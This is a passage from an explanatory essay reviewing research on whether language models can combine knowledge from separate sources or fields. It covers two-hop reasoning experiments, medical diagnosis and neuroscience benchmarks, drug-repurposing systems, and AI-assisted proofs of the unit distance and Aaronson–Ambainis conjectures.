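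Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this with Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. They first trained models to imitate those summaries. Then they paid people to compare pairs of summaries and trained a separate reward model to predict which one people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summarizing models to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original imitation models.

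| Training | Share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's summary to the author's |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, with ten times as many parameters as the next model | 43% |
| Human judgments, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| Human judgments, 6.7 billion parameters, adjusted for length | About 65% |

Every model always chose the most likely token, so the imitator already had the benefit of low temperature and still did worse than the human authors. Learning from judgments allowed a model to outperform them.

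Cunningham doubts that this was a fair comparison, because the raters had explicit criteria that the Reddit authors didn't know. Casual summaries are also easy to beat. In a separate collection of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. Simple copying did badly on Reddit posts, so the models must have learned to do more than copy. But the experiment doesn't show that they could beat a professional writing for the same raters.

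In practice, using a reward model usually works better than training the summarizing model directly on people's choices, even though the reward model learns only from those choices and can't contain more information than they do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that both methods give the same result under ideal conditions. They tested several explanations for the difference in practice and found most support for the idea that judging writing is simpler to learn than producing it. Once the reward model has learned to judge, training only has to search among ways of writing that it would score highly.

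Models can also be better at judging work than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that two small Qwen3 models could pick creative writing from their own drafts that was better than what they produced in a single attempt. Training on such judgments produced a model whose writing won 70.5% of comparisons, judged by humans, against the original 4-billion-parameter model. This result shows improvement over the original model but doesn't show that the trained model writes better than people.

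Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at verifying invented facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites work in which models produced answers better than they could check them. Training on people's judgments doesn't teach a model to prefer a better answer if those people can't tell it is better.

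## Can a model answer questions that none of its authors could?

A model can do better than choosing the right specialist for every question only if it correctly answers a question that all of its authors would get wrong. One way to do this is to combine facts that different authors knew. Cunningham uses simple algebra to show how this could work.

### Two observers and three hidden numbers

In Cunningham's model, the world consists of hidden numbers called weights. A question is a list of plus and minus signs, and its answer is the sum of the weights with those signs. Suppose there are three weights, 5, 2 and 1. Two observers, A and B, each see the answers to two questions:

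| Signs | Answer | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 8 | A and B |
| + − + | 4 | A |
| + + − | 6 | B |

Someone then asks for + − −, the first weight minus the other two. The correct answer is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

A's two questions differ only in the sign of the second weight, so their answers differ by twice that weight. The difference is 4, so A knows that the second weight is 2 and the other two add up to 6, but not how the 6 divides between them. Cunningham assumes that people start with the same expectations about every weight, so A's best guess is to split the 6 equally. B works out the third weight the same way and splits the remaining 7 equally between the first two.

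| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Answer to + − − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Observer B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Learner with both records | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The learner gets the second weight from A's records and the third from B's, then subtracts both from 8 to get the first weight. Averaging the observers' answers would give −1.5, and choosing the better observer would give −1. Only combining their records gives 2, so the learner exceeds even the super-strong standard in this example.

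The learner is no cleverer than the observers, since A would also get the right answer if A could read B's notes. The result also depends on both observers writing down only what they saw. A learner that averaged their guesses would answer −1.5.

Cunningham had not found a clear example of a question that a language model can answer accurately and no human can. The closest example he gives is GPT-3 answering questions in Catalan fairly well, though Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. This suggests that GPT-3 could state facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew.

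The algebra works only if the learner treats all the records as equations about the same three weights and solves them together. This is the hardest part, and a language model may instead store what A wrote and what B wrote without connecting the two.

### Facts that belong to different experts

In their third experiment, which used the same invented world as the other two, Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model makes such connections. For example, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither expert alone could say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps, one for each fact.

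Each expert knew a single subject and wrote nothing false, so there were no errors to average out. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the model the format, they also included 80,000 two-step facts where the same expert knew both halves. They tested it on about 65,000 two-step questions where each half was known to a different expert.

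| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with the single facts phrased in more varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the middle step before answering | Over 60% |

The model completed nearly all the single facts correctly, so it usually had both facts needed for the answer but failed to combine them. More two-step examples steadily improved its accuracy, but their supply is limited because each expert knows only so many facts that connect. Rephrasing the examples made no difference.

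Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a model to learn to join facts. A model could memorise every two-step answer separately, or it could store each single fact once and learn a general procedure for chaining them. Chaining is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed complexity of the procedure. If training favours simple solutions, the model should then learn to chain. The invented world has 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 single facts, so chaining was already simpler unless the procedure is very complex. But the model still got about two thirds of the new questions wrong.

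Writing out the middle step helps because it splits the question into two that the experts could answer. The model first writes "Galadron Abyss", as the expert on Glimmerhold would. It then only has to say who governs Galadron Abyss, as the other expert would. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns combining knowledge into choosing the right expert twice. No single expert could have given the final answer.

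It is unclear why accuracy wasn't higher. If the model gets 98% of single facts right, two independent look-ups should both succeed 96% of the time. Evidently, a model that knows a fact when completing a familiar sentence can't always use it in a chain of look-ups.

### Early evidence from real facts

Researchers had already seen the same weakness in models trained on ordinary text. In 2023, Press and colleagues named it the compositionality gap and measured it as how often a model gets a two-step question wrong when it can answer both halves separately. They found that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

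A model can give a correct answer without joining two facts, because the answer may have been in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) therefore examined the internal states of Llama 2 models as they processed phrases such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this phrase, a model could first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, Lula.

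To test the first step, the researchers replaced another song with "Superstition" and checked whether "Stevie Wonder" became more prominent in the network's internal state. It did about 70% of the time. To test the second, they strengthened this signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer to a direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did 60% of the time. Both effects appeared together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

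For some kinds of question, the evidence for both steps was much stronger, appearing in over 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a fundamental limit of the architecture or pretraining.

### Why a model can know both facts and not join them

Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), they trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents. They also showed the models 450 worked examples of two-step questions about other people. The models recalled the single facts perfectly, and they did well on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately,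 they did no better than chance.

Whether the models could join facts without writing depended on where they had learned them:

- If both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt, a model could often join them.
- If one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the questions correctly. For example, it might learn that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala and then have to name Scala's creator. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it joined roughly a third of the pairs it could have.

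The first result is evidence against the idea that models automatically combine what their authors know. When two facts appear in the same document, an author has usually connected them already. Facts from different authors are more likely to appear in separate documents, which makes them harder for a model to combine.

The order in which a network stores facts probably doesn't explain this failure. A network processes text through a stack of layers, so it can't use a fact stored in an early layer if it finds the name it needs only in a later one. But if facts were stored at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first fact in each pair into lower layers and the second into higher ones, and this didn't help.

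They suspect that the internal form a model learns for producing a name may not work when the model has to use that name as an input. When a model learns who Russ's spouse is, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but to find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a version of this explanation. They trained a small eight-layer network on made-up symbols. It learned all the single facts, but the two-step examples it trained on used only some of them. The network eventually answered new two-step questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-step examples, but if the second fact had only appeared alone, the network's accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained.

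When the network learns that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers find "Showing" and its upper layers pass it on as the answer. In a two-step question, the lower layers find "Hay", so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace. They haven't been trained to do this unless that fact appeared in the second half of a training example. This could also explain why facts from pretraining are easier to combine. A well-known fact about Scala has probably appeared in many contexts, including some where the model first had to infer that the text was about Scala.

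Zhang, Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by running the network's output through the same layers a second time. The layers that found "Hay" could then use it to look up "Showing". Written reasoning has a similar effect in an ordinary language model, because once the model has written "Hay", the name is part of the text it reads to produce the next token.

### Hints scattered across thousands of documents

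Some questions require a model to combine many small clues rather than two complete facts. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. That alone places the city somewhere on a large circle, but distances to several other cities narrow it down to Paris.

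The researchers used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply name a close neighbour. When asked which city each number stood for, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time without any written reasoning, even though no training document contained the answer.

This is closer to Cunningham's learner, which also has to find hidden values that fit all the records at once. In another test, models trained on individual coin flips had to tell whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Doing this with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities the models gave each answer were enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

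Later work found that models can also infer things about their own training. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained on examples of insecure code could say that it writes insecure code. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with the hidden cities result as examples of the ability to infer a common pattern from many observations.

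But the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 also learned simple arithmetic functions from examples that each gave one input and its output, and could usually state a rule such as x + 14. It beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two functions. Treutlein and colleagues also used special datasets in which thousands of statements gave evidence about the same few answers. In ordinary training text, the relevant clues would be rarer and mixed with much other material.

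### What recent models can join without writing

Newer models are much better at joining facts in a single step. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most likely answer would have scored below 5%.

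| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Gemini's scores are consistent with each join working about 60% of the time, which gives a 36% chance of getting two joins right. At that rate, it would correctly answer about a fifth of four-step questions, which need three joins, but every model scored at or near chance on those.

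For the Opus 4 and Gemini scores, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more computation before it has to reply. They raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that undetected reasoning inflated the scores.

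These results contradicted at least one prediction. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao expected future models to remain bad at combining facts without written reasoning. His test question was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. This question is easier than a chain, though, because a model can look up both numbers at once. Gao's harder version asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered this correctly 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did.

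A low score could also mean that a model doesn't know one of the facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by using only chains in which the model could recall each fact separately. It tested large open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. The models had to rely on memory in one version of the test, while in the other the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains.

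| Steps | Facts in the prompt | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37% to 64% |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | 12% or less |
| 6 | 29% (Kimi); the other two at chance | 2% to 6% |

Press and colleagues tested language models on two-step questions. When the models answered both steps correctly as separate questions, they still got the combined question wrong between 36% and 63% of the time. This compositionality gap has not disappeared, even in far larger models.

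Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough, either. In another test, Detkov and colleagues gave the models a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could almost always name a point directly connected to a given one, but could name a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time.

Smaller models can fail at even simpler questions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained base models with up to eight billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. The prompt contained three people's birth years and statements that other people were born in the same years, such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann." When asked for Bob's birth year, the best models were right about half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.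 Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn this skill and recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining.

### Joining facts in writing

A network that stores two facts doesn't automatically store what follows from them. Recent models can sometimes work out the conclusion internally, but they do so unreliably from memory and rarely over more than three steps. Models do much of the work of combining facts by writing out intermediate results and using each one to look up the next.

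Today's assistants can usually do this, and many can also search for facts they lack. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents from six companies on questions that required following links between documents. The agents correctly answered all the questions with two look-ups, and at least 91.7% of them when the evidence was buried among other material. Questions with four or five look-ups were harder. One agent got 68% of the four-look-up questions right when the evidence was buried. The researchers designed each question to take a set number of look-ups, but an agent may sometimes have needed fewer documents.

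But most of these questions also specify which facts to join. Anyone asked who governs the place where Glimmerhold died knows to find the place first. When nobody has noticed that two facts are connected, a model has no such guidance and must discover which intermediate step is worth writing down. Even in Abreu and colleagues' small invented world, the facts form about 1.5 billion pairs, most of which yield no useful conclusion.

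## What evidence is there that real models combine knowledge across fields?

The claim that language models combine fields can mean that a model is competent in many fields, that it draws on several of them in one task, or that it finds a connection nobody had made. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. An encyclopedia is reliable on many subjects but never uses two of them to solve a problem, and a family doctor uses several branches of medicine on one patient without discovering anything new.

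### Competence in many fields

GPQA is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Equally qualified people from other fields scored 34%, though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would give 25%.

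If the test had equal numbers of questions from the three sciences, a physicist who scored 65% on physics and 34% on the other two would get 44% overall, beating the 39% that GPT-4 scored in 2023. By the end of 2025, the best models scored above 90% on the test's most strictly checked questions, on which specialists recruited by OpenAI had scored about 70% in their own fields. These models are clearly competent in many fields, at least on questions with known answers. But because they also beat specialists in their own fields, their results can't show what a model could achieve by combining broad knowledge with only ordinary human depth in each field.

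Experts and models perform much more similarly when nobody knows the answer yet. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments were all published after March 2025, too late for the models to have trained on them. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%. The best models did slightly better than the experts across more subfields than anyone could master, but were still wrong about three quarters of the time.

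*SciPredict* also tested whether models can tell which parts of their knowledge a question needs. When experts supplied the relevant background from earlier studies, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes first, accuracy often fell. Adding those notes to the experts' background also usually lowered accuracy, because the models brought in irrelevant details and misleading assumptions.

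### Diagnosing difficult cases

Medicine is a good test of whether models combine knowledge across fields, because a single illness can affect the nerves, the blood and the gums. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) describe doctors as having either breadth, like a family physician, or depth, like a rheumatologist, and argue that AI can have both.

Some evidence comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

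*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. In each one, a doctor or AI system chooses what to ask and what to test for, and gives a diagnosis when ready. A separate language model holds the case record and gives out only the information requested.

Microsoft AI announced new results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

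| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), and each worked alone. The Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Sizov, 2026) points out that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and the study included neither.

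The study shows that one system can diagnose a wider range of cases than an individual generalist can, but not that it would beat a hospital that sent each patient to the right department. Suppose the cases came equally from ten specialties, and each specialist diagnosed 90% of cases in their own specialty and 20% of the others. Each specialist would score 27% overall, far below the system's 83%, yet the system could still lose to the right specialist in all ten specialties. The journal cases couldn't show the system beating such a hospital, because the answer key is the published diagnosis, which often took several specialists to reach.

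Reference works raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so missing facts explain some of their errors. The remaining gap of 47 points is harder to interpret, because a doctor who hasn't thought of a disease won't look it up. If the system's main advantage were its knowledge of rare diseases, its lead should be much smaller on typical emergency cases, but it shrinks only to 33 points. The system may also be better at choosing questions and weighing evidence, or the format of the exercise may suit it better than doctors.

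One of the cases does seem to have required several kinds of knowledge. According to DoNews' Chinese article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a patient had been falling repeatedly for months, bruised easily, and had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and gave a vague explanation with several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit. It suggested scurvy, and a vitamin C test confirmed it.

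That diagnosis involves surgery, nutrition and neurology, but doctors already know that scurvy can follow a bypass. The panel gets its medical knowledge from the underlying model, so a model can have the relevant facts and still need a procedure that makes it use them. In the 2025 study, the procedure raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, but Sizov reports that much of the improvement in the newer results came from stronger underlying models.

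### Predicting neuroscience results

Predicting the result of a new experiment differs from making a diagnosis because no one knows the answer yet. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" wherever needed to keep the abstract consistent. The task was to pick the real version.

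Luo and colleagues put a sentence casting the writer as an expert neuroscientist before each abstract. They then measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for 171 human experts. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that question.

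Guessing alone would score 50%, so these scores understate the gap between people and models. If both guess whenever they don't have the answer, a score of 63.4% means that people answer 27% of the questions without guessing, and 81.4% means that the models answer 63% without guessing.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the models were just detecting which sentences someone had edited. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the changed results. They also did worse when the researchers replaced some of the surrounding sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield, so they were evidently using the particular study's background and methods. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on those published early in 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online beforehand.

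BrainBench is good evidence that training on text alone can yield better predictions than experts make. Models adapted for conversation did worse than their base models, so post-training can't explain the lead. BrainBench is much weaker evidence that models combine distant fields, because all its questions come from one journal. Neuroscience does mix molecular biology, psychology and medicine, but the models beat the experts in all five of its subfields, and a model that simply knew each subfield well would be expected to do the same.

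Averaging out errors could also explain much of the lead. The human score is the average for people answering alone. If nine experts each had a 63.4% chance of being right and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 80% of the time. Real experts share some misconceptions, so an actual vote would probably do less well. But a model trained on many neuroscientists' papers may get a similar advantage without connecting anything those neuroscientists had kept separate.

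In a follow-up experiment, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) tested how much a model needs to know. They trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters only on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles. With a tokenizer suited to neuroscience vocabulary, this model scored 63%, practically the same as the experts. A version first trained on ordinary web pages scored 63.5%. A larger GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, surpassed the experts after training on the neuroscience articles.

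Expert-level prediction in neuroscience therefore doesn't require knowledge of other fields. The models in the original study scored about 18 points more than the smallest GPT-2, but they were also much larger and trained on far more text, so the difference can't be attributed to the breadth of their training. The researchers planned to test this directly by adding text from neighbouring fields such as psychology and measuring whether it helped.

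*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) gives further reason to doubt that the models predict as a scientist would. Models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, even though they had learned to predict the beginning of a paper from its end, and people don't read or reason about experiments that way.

Success in neuroscience doesn't carry over to every subject. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would work better on a set of tests. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a program that retrieved relevant papers for them. A model that has read most of the papers in a field therefore doesn't automatically use them to judge a new idea. The researchers think models can do the task with appropriate training or prompting.

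### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

A new connection between fields can be simple. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two groups of medical articles. One was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers shuts down in the cold, and the other was about the effects of eating fish oil.

| Articles on Raynaud's syndrome | Articles on fish oil |
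|---|---|
| Patients' blood is often unusually thick | Fish oil makes blood less thick |
| Their platelets tend to clump together | It makes platelets clump less |
| Their blood vessels constrict too readily | It makes blood vessels constrict less |

Swanson suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. Every fact behind the idea was in print, but nobody had proposed it because researchers who studied fish oil and those who studied Raynaud's hardly ever cited each other. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". In a small controlled trial published in 1989, fish oil delayed the onset of symptoms in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not for the others.

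Swanson's link has the same structure as a two-step question, with blood thickness as the middle step. It was difficult to find because no one had asked the question. Someone who wonders whether fish oil helps Raynaud's patients can check in a library in an afternoon. Without that question, a researcher would have to compare thousands of foods and drugs with thousands of diseases.

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had made no discoveries of this kind even though they had memorised far more than any scientist. Patel knew of no new connection they had made that led to a discovery. He reasoned that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice when one article describes a cause of a symptom and another describes something that counteracts it.

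One possible answer is that models couldn't combine facts from separate documents without writing out the steps, as the experiments with invented facts suggest. Another is that they weren't searching for connections, since a chatbot runs only when it receives a request, whereas a person may notice a connection while walking or washing up. The essayist Gwern Branwen proposed in 2025 that developers could address this by running a model continuously on random pairs of concepts and having a second model discard the dull results. Branwen expected most of this computation to be wasted. If Branwen is right, the lack of discoveries was partly due to how people used the models.

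### Drug uses tested in the laboratory

Since then, researchers have built systems that do look for connections. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, in which copies of the Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them against each other. Asked for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, it suggested KIRA6, among others. In laboratory tests, KIRA6 reduced the survival of leukaemia cells at low concentrations. But the connection was a small step, because KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, which researchers had already proposed as a target in the same leukaemia in 2016.

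In May 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, reported a case closer to Swanson's. It used its system, Robin, to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested that it might help to make certain cells behind the retina better at clearing away debris, and eventually proposed ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma. People ran the experiments, and ripasudil did increase debris clearing in cultured cells. According to FutureHouse, nobody had proposed the drug for this disease before.

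Both suggestions passed a laboratory test, which no model's suggestion had done when Patel asked. But Swanson's suggestion passed a trial in people, and many compounds that affect cells in a dish fail in patients. Glaucoma and macular degeneration are also both eye diseases, so the same specialist might read about both.

It can be hard to tell how new such an idea is. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It answered that the pieces take their tails from different viruses, which Penadés's team had spent years establishing and had not yet published. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to the team's 2023 paper, which described how these pieces of DNA take virus tails. Penadés thought the parts had already been published separately and the system had put them together.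 If he was right, the system did combine separate facts, but they all came from the subject his own group studies.

### Number theory and the unit distance problem

The best-documented example of a model linking different fields comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved his conjecture about the answer. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then simplified the proof and traced where its ideas came from.

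Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. A grid contains many equal distances because some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so from any point well inside the grid, you can reach a point √65 away by moving 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up. Counting all directions, there are 16 such moves. If you shrink the grid so that √65 becomes one unit, each point well inside the grid has 16 other points one unit away.

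With more points, you can choose a number with more such sums, so the number of partners per point grows, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that n points give at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. The Decoder reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, puts the gain at about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

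A mathematician can treat each point of the grid as a number, a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The OpenAI proof replaces these numbers with number fields, which are larger number systems built from the solutions of more complicated equations. A number field has a degree, which roughly says how many independent coordinates its numbers need. The proof works in three steps:

1. It finds many numbers in the field whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Each is a possible move between two points, like the 16 moves on the grid.
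2. It takes a regular, high-dimensional arrangement of points and connects those that differ by one of these moves.
3. It keeps a single complex coordinate of each point, which places all the points on a plane. Since the moves have size 1 in every coordinate, the connected points are still one unit apart.

The number of moves has to grow quickly as the degree rises, and the arrangement has to stay dense enough. Number theorists already knew how to achieve each separately.

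| Ingredient | Origin, according to Alon and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The square grid as a set of points from a number field | Erdős's own construction is the simplest case |
| Many numbers of size 1 | Similar to an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh about a different problem |
| An endless series of fields that stay dense enough | Golod and Shafarevich; Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later proved a stronger version |
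| Letting the degree grow without limit to build sets of points on a plane | New in the AI proof |

This looks a lot like Swanson's discovery, since the parts were in print and the specialists in each field mostly worked on other problems. Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry, and many outside it, had thought about the question. But most experts thought the conjecture was true, so they had little reason to search number theory for a counterexample. The model wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" in its reasoning when it turned in that direction.

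Mathematicians already knew of some links between the two subjects, however. Alon and colleagues write that using number fields for a counterexample was not altogether new, and that Alon had already remarked on the connection between such geometric problems and number theory. Mathematicians had also used the same endless series of fields to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Those problems are naturally high-dimensional, whereas Erdős's is set in the plane. The model extended a known connection to a problem where almost nobody expected it to apply.

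Besides joining the parts, the model had to adapt the counting argument to produce many numbers where the original needed only one. It also had to balance several quantities that grow together. Its first version was more complicated than necessary in places, and Sawin simplified it. This is some evidence that the model had not found a finished argument in its training text. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, another of the nine, as saying that models can have original and ingenious ideas.

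### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

A second proof from 2026 shows why solving a famous problem isn't automatically evidence of combining distant fields. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, concerns formulas that take a string of zeros and ones and return a number between 0 and 1. It states that if the formula is fairly simple and its output varies enough, at least one input bit must have a noticeable influence on the output. Without the requirement that the output vary, the average of a thousand bits would be a counterexample, because it is almost always close to one half and no single bit affects it much.

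Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out a class of quantum speedups that most researchers already doubted. On most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random bits with vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer.

David Turturean found the proof with a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence and a non-public Anthropic model. Four computer scientists then worked through the proof and explained it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They divide it into four main steps and connect each to earlier work on probabilistic combinatorics and on the analysis of Boolean functions, the mathematics of formulas with yes-or-no inputs. One step, for example, resembles a lemma that David Reimer used to prove an inequality about independent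 random events.

Anyone working on the conjecture would naturally look to the analysis of Boolean functions, which is closely related to probabilistic combinatorics. The proof may be at least as original as the unit distance result, but its originality seems to lie in finding the right intermediate statements, so it is better evidence of depth than of an ability to combine knowledge across fields.

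For many other solved problems, nobody has yet given such an account. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The code establishes that the theorem is true, but until mathematicians explain the main ideas, we can't tell from it whether they came from one field or several.

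The same applies to most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and may include many links between distant fields. But we can't tell from a count of solved problems which proofs join two fields and which are long calculations within one.

### Training, search and proof checking

Something other than breadth could explain even the unit distance proof. OpenAI attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model. The model's persistence probably came from reinforcement learning, which could have taught it to question the accepted answer, try a construction, notice why it fails and try another. It probably learned Ellenberg and Venkatesh's argument earlier, by imitating text such as number theorists' papers.

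Long searches matter for the same reason. A model that can write for hours can test one possible connection after another, whereas a chatbot in 2023 had to answer almost at once. This could explain much of the change in the record since Patel asked, even if models haven't become any better at noticing connections spontaneously.

Many attempts can also make a rare success look like a reliable ability. If a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a certain proof, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in a thousand independent attempts. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics of the unit distance proof "in one shot", so nobody guided it through the argument, but they don't mention how many other problems OpenAI tried. For the October manuscripts, Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems,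 mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a remarkable rate for research problems, but mathematicians are most likely to write about the most striking results, which are a small and unrepresentative selection.

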